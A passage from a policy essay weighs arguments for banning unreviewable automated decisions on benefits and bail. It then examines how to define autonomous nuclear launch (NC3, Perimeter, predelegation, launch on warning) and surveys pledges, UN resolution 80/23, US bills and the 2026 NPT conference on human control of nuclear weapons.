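The argument from respect holds that a person can understand reasons and give her own, and that anyone who decides about her rights ought to respect this ability by telling her why and letting her answer. It also holds that this duty remains even if the decision is correct, so the argument does not depend on the error rate. On this view, an unreviewable decision violates the duty and so wrongs even the tenant whose payment the city was right to stop.

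Campaigners often express this as a matter of dignity. Automated Decision Research's *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions* (2022) quotes an EU expert group that wanted people treated as "moral subjects, rather than merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored".

Huq disputes the second premise by noting that the state often acts without giving reasons. Legislators pass laws without agreeing on the justification, and the US Supreme Court declines most cases without explanation. He argues that the state could not function if every official act required full reasons. However, the premise concerns decisions about one person's rights rather than general laws, and due process already requires reasons for some of those decisions.

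He also argues that machine decisions do have reasons, which their designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. Those choices can explain why the city has an income limit and compares payroll records, but they can't explain to the tenant why the city believes she works at a bakery.

His most interesting objection is that a machine's decision may be better for people's dignity. A benefit claimant may have to describe her failures to a stranger who is rude, hurried or prejudiced, and she may prefer to fill in a form. This is plausible, and it counts against the stronger ban, which would require a human decision even for people who don't want one. A right to review lets the claimant choose, so she can accept the machine's decision without meeting an official.

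Another objection is that people also make secret decisions with inadequate appeals, like the committee that refuses visas without giving reasons. This is true, and the argument from respect gives no reason to treat the committee more leniently, so a ban limited to machines is too narrow in principle. A legislator might still start with software because of its scale, but she would need the argument from error to defend that choice.

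Studies of whether people find automated decisions fair have had mixed results. Some participants in a 2018 study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, which Huq quotes, thought it unfair in itself for an algorithm to make an important decision from past data. Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that people judged algorithms about as fair as managers at scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating staff. Theo Araujo and colleagues (2020) surveyed 958 people in the Netherlands, who rated automated decisions about as highly as those of human experts, and in some high-impact cases higher. Christopher Starke and colleagues (2022) reviewed 58 studies and found that people's judgments depended heavily on context.

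In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia found that Americans who read about legal disputes considered human judges fairer than artificial ones. The gap shrank when the artificial judge gave the parties a hearing and an understandable decision. This suggests that people mind the lack of a hearing and an understandable decision, which review would provide, somewhat more than the lack of a human decision-maker.

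Most of these experiments use invented cases, and someone who has just lost her benefit may react differently from a volunteer. Opinions can also change, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may one day demand decisions by AI. Such a change would weaken the claim that automated decisions reduce public trust in the state, but it would not refute the argument from respect, which is about what officials owe people.

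### Someone to answer for the decision

One argument for a ban is that people who hold power over others' rights should have to justify how they use it and bear the consequences, which software cannot do. On this view, a decision that no one can be made to defend is an illegitimate use of power. If no person made the decision, the programmer can blame the agency, the agency can blame the data, and the minister can say he was not informed.

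The argument is weakest where it infers that no person is responsible because no person made the decision. In Australia, people chose to use averaging, and the royal commission investigated them by name. It recommended that the public service commissioner be able to inquire into agency heads' conduct even after they have left. The Michigan court likewise held that people can sue the state for violating their constitutional rights without first finding an official who decided their case. A law could therefore place responsibility on whoever adopts a system and leave the individual decisions to software.

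But responsibility at the top is slow and remote. The Michigan claimants waited seven years to learn that they could seek damages, and a royal commission cannot restore anyone's rent within a week. A reviewer with authority must answer the tenant now. This supports a ban on unreviewable decisions, as long as the reviewer can question the rule or refer it to someone who can.

The argument gives little support to the stronger ban. A clerk who signs every decision is easy to identify, but she may have no control over the program and may be blamed in place of the people who do. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines whether such arrangements legitimise bad systems.

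### The unusual case

People who write rules or train models work from the cases they expect, but they cannot foresee every circumstance that ought to change a decision. A person who hears the case may recognise such a circumstance and act on it, which software that only applies the rule will not do.

Huq objects to the middle step. Human judgment helps in an unusual case only if the law allows an exception, and the law often fixes a closed list of relevant facts. An unexpected circumstance then has no legal effect, however sympathetic the official is. Dutch parents explained to officials and judges why one receipt was missing, but the all-or-nothing rule made the explanation useless.

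The power to make exceptions can also do harm, because officials may use it to favor people like themselves. Several studies of sentencing found that racial disparities grew along with the differences between judges. Written reasons and regular comparison of outcomes can limit the problem but are unlikely to eliminate it.

A related complaint is that software judges people by the group they resemble. Huq replies that humans generalise too, and that group evidence is often good enough for a prediction. He makes a partial exception for findings about the past that assign responsibility. In his example, a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time. While the owner is out, she can bet that the screen is blue, but only a friend who walks past and sees it has evidence that would have been different if the screen had been another colour.

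He thinks the exception matters little because governments mostly use machine learning to predict. But Robodebt and MiDAS, which needed no machine learning, both drew conclusions about the past. The claimant's average wage for the quarter does not show whether she worked in the week in question. The agency used that average to accuse her of fraud, so she could reasonably demand evidence about that week.

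An office can catch most unusual cases without having an official read every file. Software can decide the ordinary cases if people can easily tell an official about an exception, as German taxpayers can in a free-text field on their tax returns. Some people will still fail to do so, so the office also has to look for signs that something is wrong.

Decisions that depend mostly on judgment are different, such as a court's decision whether to take a child from her parents. Almost every such case is unusual in some respect. Huq, too, thinks machines are currently unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component.

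### What human handling costs

The most practical objection to the stronger ban is the time it requires. Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 applications a month. If an official spends 20 minutes on each, the office needs more than 3,300 hours, or about 22 full-time staff. If software decides and 5% of applicants ask for a review that takes an hour, the office needs 500 hours, or between three and four people, and the remaining applicants get an answer at once. Under the stronger ban, an office that cannot hire the extra staff will build up a backlog, and people with no savings will wait for money they are entitled to.

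On these figures, review is better than having a person decide every case, but this assumes that the software is good. If it wrongly refuses thousands of people, the reviews may take longer than careful decisions would have. By early May 2017, the Michigan agency had re-examined 14,454 determinations in four months and had almost as many left.

### What each ban would need

Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reserves red lines for harms that no safeguard can prevent. By that standard, the ban on unreviewable decisions is a condition on automation rather than a red line, because an office can usually comply by providing a working review.

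On that understanding, the argument from respect supports the ban most securely, because it holds however accurate the software is. The argument from scale is a reason to also require an agency that loses an appeal to search for everyone else affected by the same fault. Without that requirement, the ban would have left much of Robodebt in place.

The stronger ban needs a further premise. One possible premise is that review would come too late, as it does after deportation to a dangerous country or months in prison. Another is that the decision depends mainly on judgment that nobody can write into a rule. Both are true of sentencing and the removal of children, so the stronger ban is well founded there. Neither applies to most decisions about benefits and loans, provided that the office suspends harmful decisions during an appeal and answers first applications quickly.

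A third argument, which would cover every automated decision, is that people have a right to a human judge of their affairs simply because they are human. Huq suspects that this is little more than an aesthetic preference. The studies of fairness do not settle whether he is correct, but a right that could keep benefit claimants waiting for months needs a better defence than its supporters have given so far.

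Bail remains a difficult case. Nobody can check a prediction about a defendant until it is too late to help him, and months in jail awaiting trial are as irreversible as a short sentence. These are reasons to have a judge decide. But if Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates are even roughly right, requiring judges to rely on their own predictions would keep many people in jail whom the model would have released. A court could let the model release people automatically and require a hearing before a judge for everyone else, although judges might then be more suspicious of the defendants who remained.

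## What counts as an autonomous nuclear launch

A nuclear launch involves many decisions, unlike a bail hearing, which ends in one decision by one judge. Software contributes to some of these decisions before a leader has heard of an attack, and others come after the leader has given the order. The scope of a ban on autonomous nuclear launch depends on which of them a human must make.

### How an American launch would work

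Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, links, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide whether to use nuclear weapons and send orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites some estimates that the American version has 250 separate systems. They all serve the president, who alone can order a launch.

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if another country fired missiles at the United States. Satellites detect the heat of the engines almost at once. Ground stations process the signal and pass it to command centres in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon, where duty officers report how confident they are that an attack is under way. Radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where the missiles started. The officers want both kinds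 of evidence because a fault in an infrared satellite is unlikely to affect a radar as well.

If the warning looks credible, the officers bring increasingly senior people into a conference call. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president immediately. When the president wants to discuss a nuclear strike, the Pentagon's command centre convenes a formal decision conference. The president can choose from a "black book" of prepared strikes, ask for a new plan, or wait to see whether the missiles land.

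The president gives the order using a code from a card. This code only verifies the president's identity. The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters that contains the chosen plan, the time to fire and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews check the message against codes in their safes. At the silos, they enter the plan's number, their computers set the targets, and the officers turn their keys. Five two-person crews share control of 50 missiles, and two crews are enough to launch them, so the launch can go ahead even if the other three refuse.

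Missiles from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2020). Sending the order takes about a minute, and firing the silo missiles takes about two more. Analysts estimate that a president who wants to fire before the enemy's warheads land would have less than ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had six. If officers reached the president four minutes after a launch from Russia and radars detected the missiles at ten minutes, the president would have only satellite data for the first six minutes of the discussion.

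### Where software and AI already work

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that American early-warning systems are already semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and human operators judge whether a track is a threat. Russia may have automated more of the process. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book on Russia's arsenal, a warning of a large enough attack might pass automatically to the highest commanders before lower-level officers have confirmed it.

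Most publicly known AI projects concern warning and analysis. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. Agahi adds that in September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* reports that AI is also entering systems that predict launches. Such predictions are harder to check than a launch warning because no missile is in flight for satellites or radar to detect.

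Other uses of AI are further from the launch decision. According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the US Air Force wants an AI interface for Minuteman III maintenance data, which is spread across about 60 disconnected systems. Scharre and Depp (2026) mention work on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3).

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to integrate AI into nuclear command, but Scharre and Depp think that nuclear operations are clearly a lower priority for AI at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The known American projects fit Scharre and Depp's account better. But AI could also enter NC3 through other command systems. The Pentagon's strategy for linking its forces relies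 on AI to interpret data, and Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3.

### Narrow and wide definitions

The definition used so far is narrow, because a launch counts as autonomous only if no human decided on that particular use. It covers the hypothetical missile system whose software fires when a threshold is reached, but not software that informs the president's decision or carries it out.

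Some former American officials would draw the line in about the same place. Chris McGuire, who worked on the question at the White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that a rule of "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) would be "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be hugely beneficial for early warning. He would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president.

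A ban that only stops AI from making the final launch decision may be too narrow, because a president who makes that decision can still have little influence over the outcome if software has already determined what she believes and which options she has. A wider ban could also cover AI that assesses the warning, drafts the options, selects the targets or transmits the order.

A ban on AI that assesses warnings would cover software that reports to officers that an attack is 95% certain. It would also cover Northrop Grumman's filter, which might prevent a false alarm but, if faulty, could hide a real missile. Drafters would also have to decide whether to ban only AI or all automation. The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a ban that copied it would not cover a system that fires at a fixed threshold. Including all automation would prohibit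 the radar tracking that states have used for decades.

AI that drafts the options is a more plausible target for a ban. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders under pressure may receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. But human planners also restrict the president's choices. After Jimmy Carter complained that the black book of strike options was too complicated for a quick decision, they cut it down to a list that a former military aide compared to a breakfast menu. The planners had years to prepare those options, and lawyers reviewed them.

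Plans drafted during a crisis still get a shortened legal review, and for now planners can draft only small strikes quickly. AI could draft a strike with hundreds of weapons in minutes, but lawyers could hardly review it in that time. A ban could therefore allow AI to help with plans that people have time to examine, and forbid the president's staff from offering her a plan that nobody has checked.

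A ban on software that selects targets has to distinguish choosing targets from assigning missiles to them. Silo computers already assign the missiles when a crew enters a plan number. A president who orders that plan has approved the objectives and scale of the attack, though she may not know every aiming point. If software added targets after she approved the plan, no human would have decided to attack them, and even the narrow definition could cover that part of the attack.

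Software that only transmits an order does not replace the president's decision, but it may remove other people who could have stopped the launch. General Robert Kehler, a former head of the US nuclear command, told Knight-Boyle that officers who received an unexpected launch order from the president would ask why, and they have a legal duty to refuse an illegal one. Software that relayed every authenticated order would not provide this check. The narrow definition permits such software because it requires only one human decision, while a ban that required human action at every step would prohibit it.

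### Perimeter

Soviet planners feared that an attack might kill their leaders before they could respond, so they built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, as a reserve channel for launch orders. Its command rockets fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes and broadcast the order and the codes. Missiles in silos can then fire without action by their crews.

*The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* lists three conditions for a launch without a direct order from the supreme commander. Equipment must confirm that the command centre has lost contact with him, sensors must record nuclear explosions on national territory, and he must have authorised this type of retaliation beforehand. A central or reserve command centre can then launch with its own codes. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, adds that a reserve post must establish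 that it has lost the General Staff's central command post.

The role of the people at that post is less certain. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* quotes the writer David Hoffman, who says duty officers in deep underground bunkers could launch the command rockets once the conditions were met. Podvig says nobody knows how much freedom the operators would have. He cites 1980s Soviet documents that discuss an automatic mode, which leaders could have switched on in a dangerous period after warning the enemy. The idea did not win enough support, and according to the documents, the system never operated that way.

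RAND, an American research institute, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders. This description and Podvig's account could both be true, although they seem to conflict, if an officer in a bunker makes the decision rather than the leaders. Podvig's evidence is better, but it concerns a Soviet system. Warrior Maven reports that someone named Yesin said Perimeter has since been "improved", though nobody seems to know what he meant.

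The narrow definition would cover Perimeter's automatic mode but not the system as Podvig describes it, in which someone still has to assess the situation and decide. A wide ban on automated transmission would cover both. Russia could therefore accept a narrow ban and keep the system Podvig describes, but other states might reasonably doubt whether the officers in the bunker are free to refuse.

### Orders given in advance

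In Perimeter's original design, which the Soviet Union later rejected, the leader could activate the system at the first signs of an attack. The command rockets would then launch automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a certain period. The leader could cancel the launch after a false alarm, and an enemy who killed him would still face retaliation.

Suppose a leader activates such a system at 2:00 and dies ten minutes later, and the rockets launch at 2:30. When he activated it, he didn't yet know whether an attack had begun, and nobody made that judgment afterwards. A defender of the system would say that he still decided on this use, since he knew which enemy he feared and what the system would do. But the launch relied on treating silence as consent, much as the city did when the tenant in hospital failed to answer its letter.

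A launch is autonomous when the president leaves a machine to establish a fact on which the launch depends, such as whether bombs have fallen on Washington. By that test, the narrow definition covers the system that the leader activated at 2:00. A delay alone does not make a launch autonomous. The American order includes a time to fire, and if the president sets that time half an hour ahead, the missiles still carry out her decision. A state could escape the ban by defining "decision" loosely enough to include any human order given during the same crisis.

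States have different reasons to want such a loophole. A government that fears losing its leaders in the first minutes of an attack may see an automatic response as protection. ChinaTalk claims in the introduction to its interview that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. A country that expects its command centres and submarines to survive has less to gain from an automatic response.

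A leader can also give this advance authority to people, which is called predelegation. President Eisenhower introduced it in 1956 by allowing air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. In 1959 he approved instructions that let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach him or had no time to do so. Early in 1961 McGeorge Bundy, an adviser to President Kennedy, warned the president that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative.

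The United States gradually withdrew these powers as its warning and communications improved. The last formal power to be withdrawn let the head of North American air defence use low-yield weapons under strict conditions. It existed from the 1960s until 1992, according to Knight-Boyle. Kehler said the United States withdrew the powers because "the risks outweighed the benefits".

A narrowly defined ban on autonomous launch does not cover predelegation, because an officer decides on the particular use. A ban that required a decision by the head of state would prohibit predelegation, and would also prohibit Perimeter's reserve command post from launching after the leadership had died, even if the officers there deliberated for an hour. Russia would have good reason to object, and any state that feared a first strike on its capital might object too.

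Predelegation can make a nuclear launch nearly as automatic as a machine would. Until 1968, American standing orders codenamed "Furtherance" called for an "automatic" full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders applied even if only one of those countries had attacked, or if the attack was not nuclear. President Johnson's advisers all recommended major changes, and he accepted them. An officer following the old orders would have launched without deciding whether to. A ban meant to ensure human judgment must also give the officer authority to decide against a launch.

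### A president with six minutes

Launch on warning means firing after sensors indicate an attack but before its warheads arrive. Suppose satellites indicate that 200 missiles are on their way from Russia, radar can't yet detect them, and the president, who has six minutes to decide, orders a launch. The narrow definition does not cover this launch because a human made the decision. She also had the authority to refuse, but she had very little time and no independent evidence, so a ban that required meaningful human control could cover it.

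The United States would oppose such a ban because it keeps the option of launching its missiles before incoming ones can destroy them. Russia would probably oppose it too. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at it or its allies, and a 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other weapons from the air or space. Podvig thinks the wording may be partly meant to keep attackers uncertain.

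The Soviet Union had a procedure that gave its leaders more time to decide. After a warning, they could issue a preliminary command that connected the links needed for a launch but did not order one. They then expected to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before deciding, which they could do because they thought enough missiles would survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would remain after an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Podvig suspects that Russia's basic procedure has not changed much since. If he is right, a ban on launch on warning would constrain Russia less than its doctrine suggests.

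The president might also have an AI adviser that combines the satellite data with intelligence reports and recommends a launch. Suppose she and her predecessors have followed its advice in every exercise. As with the bank clerk who refuses nearly everyone below the cut-off, agreement alone does not prove that she has no influence. But unlike the bank, she has no record of real cases, and her behavior in exercises may be a poor guide to what she would do with missiles in the air. One test would be to give her wrong recommendations in some exercises and see how often she rejected them.

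The narrow definition would not cover an AI that advises the president, since the president still gives the order. A wide ban could prohibit AI from recommending a launch but still let it report reasons for doubt, such as a sensor that has behaved strangely. But if the AI normally reported doubts, a president might take the absence of any as advice to launch.

States are unlikely to agree on where a machine's advice becomes a decision. As the Arms Control Association points out, they have no agreed definitions for keeping a human in the loop, and any test of how leaders use such advice would reveal some of their most closely guarded procedures. A government could also argue that its president already relies on generals in much the same way. That argument is somewhat persuasive, because if a president always followed her top general's advice, most people would still say that she had made the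 decision, though they might think she had made it badly.

### Choices after the launch

Some weapons can change course after a human has ordered the launch. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which separates from its rocket and manoeuvres towards its target, can depart from the path an enemy predicted. If its software only avoids defences on the way to a target that a human chose, the software has not decided to use a nuclear weapon. Even a broad ban would have little reason to cover route changes, although they can take a weapon over a third country that the leader who ordered the launch wanted to avoid.

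A machine might also choose the target after a human has ordered the launch. For example, a nuclear torpedo sent to destroy a naval base might take three days to cross an ocean, find the entrance blocked, and attack a port 200 kilometres away instead. A human decided on this use if "use" means firing the weapon, but the machine decided on it if "use" means exploding the weapon at a particular place. Whether the narrow definition covers the torpedo therefore depends on how its drafters define "use". Approving a list of alternative targets in advance would help only partly, because the torpedo would still select which city to destroy.

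The war might also end during the torpedo's three-day journey, and without a reliable way to call the torpedo off, nobody could stop the attack. A ban could require that people be able to cancel an attack until the weapon arrives, but this would prohibit ordinary ballistic missiles too, because nobody can recall them after launch.

A mobile launcher may move while a missile is in flight, so states that want to destroy mobile launchers have a reason to leave some choice of target to the weapon. A state that relies on mobile launchers for retaliation would want the ban to cover weapons that can make that choice.

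### How much a ban can cover

A narrow ban can be fairly clear once its drafters define "decision" and "use". It would prohibit the automatic form of Perimeter, but the Soviet Union rejected that form, and few states now say they want anything similar. The United States, Britain, France and China have all publicly endorsed human control of nuclear use in some form. A narrow ban would therefore require no visible change from most governments.

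Wider bans cover more of the ways software could lead people into a nuclear war, and they also cover equipment and procedures that states already use. Depending on the wording, they could prohibit radar tracking, the targeting computers at missile silos, Perimeter's command rockets and launch on warning. Nuclear-armed states would have to give some of these up or negotiate an exception for each, which would mean describing systems they prefer to keep secret.

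Drafters could strengthen the narrow ban without going that far by requiring a human to decide after the event that is supposed to justify the launch, and by forbidding standing orders that leave that person no choice. This would prohibit the system the leader activated at 2:00 and orders like Furtherance, without restricting radars and targeting computers. It would still permit the president to launch after six minutes on evidence from one set of satellites.

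## Laws and pledges on human control of nuclear weapons

No nuclear-armed state has joined a treaty that requires a human to decide on nuclear use. Several have made public pledges to keep humans in control, and the UN General Assembly and the US Congress have adopted texts that support the same principle. These pledges and texts differ in how much of the process between a warning and a launch a human must control.

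### Three wordings

The United States and China made the narrowest pledge. The White House said that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024) reports that China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, but that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The two governments had held their first formal talks on AI in May 2024, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

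In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France have nearly identical policies.

The UN General Assembly adopted the widest wording on 1 December 2025 in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems as a whole.

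The table applies the three wordings to systems like those in the previous section.

| System | US–China pledge | US, British and French policy | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software launches missiles when a warning passes a threshold | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| Software rates a warning and no officer checks the rating | Allowed | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| AI recommends a launch to the president | Allowed | Allowed if people can check the advice | Allowed if people supervise the system |
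| Software relays the president's order to the missiles without a crew | Allowed | Breaks it | Breaks it |
| A network reroutes messages around a broken cable with no one watching | Allowed | Depends on the message | Breaks it, read literally |

The US–China pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government would break it if a president received a machine assessment that no person had checked, chose from a list of options written by a machine, and had a machine carry out the order.

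The American, British and French wording covers those earlier and later steps, but how far it reaches depends on what counts as a "critical" action. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine without human involvement, and the whole warning depends on that detection. If detection is an action critical to informing the president, the United States has never followed its own policy. The policy makes more sense if it requires people to examine the satellite's data before the president relies on it, as duty officers now do, but none of the three governments has said how much examination is enough.

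The resolution, by contrast, is so broad that no state could follow it literally, because any large communications network does some things without human supervision. A government could reply that people control the network as long as they design it, test it and can switch it off. That is reasonable when the network responds automatically to a broken cable, but the same argument would also permit an automatic launch based on a threshold that planners set years in advance.

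### The four paragraphs of resolution 80/23

The resolution has four operative paragraphs, which contain what the Assembly asks for or decides. In the first, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". The word "including" means the demand also applies to older automation, such as a system that fires at a fixed threshold, so nobody has to decide what counts as AI to apply it.

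In the second, narrower paragraph, the Assembly urges "nuclear-weapon States" to publish policies under which NC3 systems that integrate AI stay under human control and do not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It also asks them to put the policies into practice and to tell other governments how they have done so, though only voluntarily and without prejudice to national security. In the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), "nuclear-weapon State" means one of the five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. If the phrase has that meaning here, the paragraph does not apply to India, Israel, Pakistan or North Korea.

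In the third paragraph, the Assembly stresses an urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which existing disarmament bodies would work out. The fourth puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

None of this is legally binding. Mexico, which led the work on the text, told the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament committee, that the text created no new process or mechanism and would cost the UN nothing, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly did not define "control" or "oversight". An officer on the loop who has four minutes to abort a launch arguably provides oversight, but the text does not establish whether he has control.

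Some of the states that voted for the resolution saw these weaknesses. In the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland complained that the text did not consider what is specific about human control of nuclear weapons and said too little about how the follow-up should work. Switzerland also thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Egypt regretted that the sponsors had made the text much less ambitious in trying to win over the nuclear-weapon states, which "still elected to turn their back".

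### How the nuclear-armed states voted

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, as did three states without nuclear weapons, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

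*Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) summarises the reasons some nuclear-armed states gave for their votes on the resolution. Russia said it was too early for the Assembly to discuss the subject, because the nuclear-weapon states had not yet discussed it among themselves. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text left out the potential benefits of AI for NC3. China gave similar reasons for abstaining. Pakistan thought the resolution left out risks from AI beyond NC3 and did not account for differences in how nuclear states run these systems and how much they disclose about them. The paper gives no reasons for India, Israel or North Korea.

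The Western objection has some basis in the text. The Assembly mentions only one benefit of AI, that it might help verify disarmament, and doesn't mention better warning or fewer false alarms. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for protection, abstained because it wanted more balance between risks and opportunities. But paragraph 1 only requires people to control and oversee warning systems, and doesn't forbid AI in them. The three Western governments say they already maintain human control and oversight of everything critical.

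Oddly, Britain and France voted against a resolution whose preamble takes note of their own policy. Paragraph 2 addresses states that have not yet published such a policy, so it would have put more pressure on Russia than on either country. Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about how they behave. Another vote that day supports this explanation. The Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military by 167 votes to 5, and neither Britain nor France opposed it or abstained. They seem to have objected to outsiders setting standards for nuclear command.

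The United States opposed the broader resolution. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes its delegation warning of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. A government with this view would have had a second reason to vote against both resolutions, although the statement was not about the nuclear one.

The votes show that governments which say they accept human control did not want the General Assembly to demand it of them. They are poor evidence that any of these states wants machines to launch its weapons.

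### American law and bills

US legislators have tried three approaches to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, the first of which was a ban on spending. In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey, Representative Ted Lieu and colleagues from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have prohibited spending federal money on using an autonomous weapons system without "meaningful human control" to launch a nuclear weapon, or to select or engage targets for a launch. Congress may struggle to limit a president's authority as commander-in-chief directly, but it controls the money the armed forces need to build or run a launch system.

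The bill defined meaningful human control as human control of the selection and engagement of targets and of the time, location and manner of use. This would have covered the nuclear torpedo in the previous section, because no human would have chosen the port it attacked. The definition did not include what a person needs to exercise that control, such as time and reliable information, so a president who approved a launch after six minutes based on data from a single sensor would have satisfied it.

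The bill also defined an autonomous weapons system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition fits a drone that searches for tanks. It fits less clearly when warning software sends a launch order to missiles whose targets planners chose years ago, because the software engages targets but doesn't obviously select them. A court would probably have read the bill in light of its title and applied it anyway, but drafters could avoid the argument by banning the launch without mentioning selection.

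Congress did not pass the bill. Instead, it included a statement of policy in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, which Biden signed in December 2024. The section states that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, the measures that prevent an accidental or unauthorised launch. The policy covers how the weapons function, how messages from commanders are validated, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President".

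The most useful word in the section is "positive", which means that someone must act before the weapon fires, such as by turning a key. A system that launches unless an officer stops it would conflict with that principle, because the officer would not have to act. The wording also protects crews who might question an order, which the US–China pledge does not. But the phrase covers the execution of the president's decision and not the information the president relies on, so the section is narrower in that respect than the 2022 policy. The section also sets no penalty, and "should not" leaves the Pentagon considerable discretion.

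Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill of March 2026 would return to a prohibition. According to her office's summary, *AI Guardrails Act*, it would forbid the Department of Defense to use AI to launch or detonate nuclear weapons, conduct mass surveillance inside the United States, or run lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The summary supports the rapid adoption of AI elsewhere in the armed forces. It argues that some decisions must stay with humans "regardless of the merits of AI-enabled decision-making", so a more accurate system would not be exempt.

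The scope of the nuclear ban would depend on how the bill defines the use of AI in a launch. A broad definition could cover AI that transmits the order or steers the missile. The summary explains the ban in terms of the decision to launch, which should rest "solely with the Commander in Chief, not machines". Taken literally, "solely" would also rule out predelegation. The summary mentions no exceptions, though it is short and might leave them out. A ban limited to AI could also fail to cover a program that launches when a fixed threshold is reached.

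### The NPT conference of 2026

The parties to the NPT meet about every five years to review it, and the conference in New York in April and May 2026 gave non-nuclear states another chance to get a commitment on human control. An outcome document would have carried more weight than the Assembly's resolution because it would have needed consensus, including the agreement of the five nuclear-weapon states.

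The review conference's first draft mentioned maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the drafters had dropped this by the fourth revision, along with measures against interference in command and control. That revision had more about discussing the "risks and benefits" of emerging technologies, which is close to what the Western states had wanted from the General Assembly.

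Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, say that Russia had objected to the reference as unnecessary. Supporters of the reference included the Non-Aligned Movement, which represents most developing countries, along with Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system.

Russia's objection is hard to interpret. A government that already keeps humans in control might call the language unnecessary. But Russia also has Perimeter, the command system that worries other states most in this context. If officers really do make the launch decision there, Russia would have given up little by accepting a sentence in a consensus document.

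Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states want to keep human control as a bargaining chip for later negotiations. Their evidence doesn't establish this, since Russia is the only state they name as objecting, and under consensus one objection can be enough. The United States said it had been ready to accept the fourth revision, but this doesn't show that it wanted the sentence removed. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to cut specific commitments from the drafts, but the commitments it describes concern the number and role of nuclear weapons, not AI.

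Even after the language was removed, the conference ended on 22 May without a document, mainly because the United States and Iran could not agree on a paragraph about Iran's nuclear programme. If they had agreed, the document would still have contained nothing about human control. The next review conference is in 2031.

### India's statement and the declaration in Shenzhen

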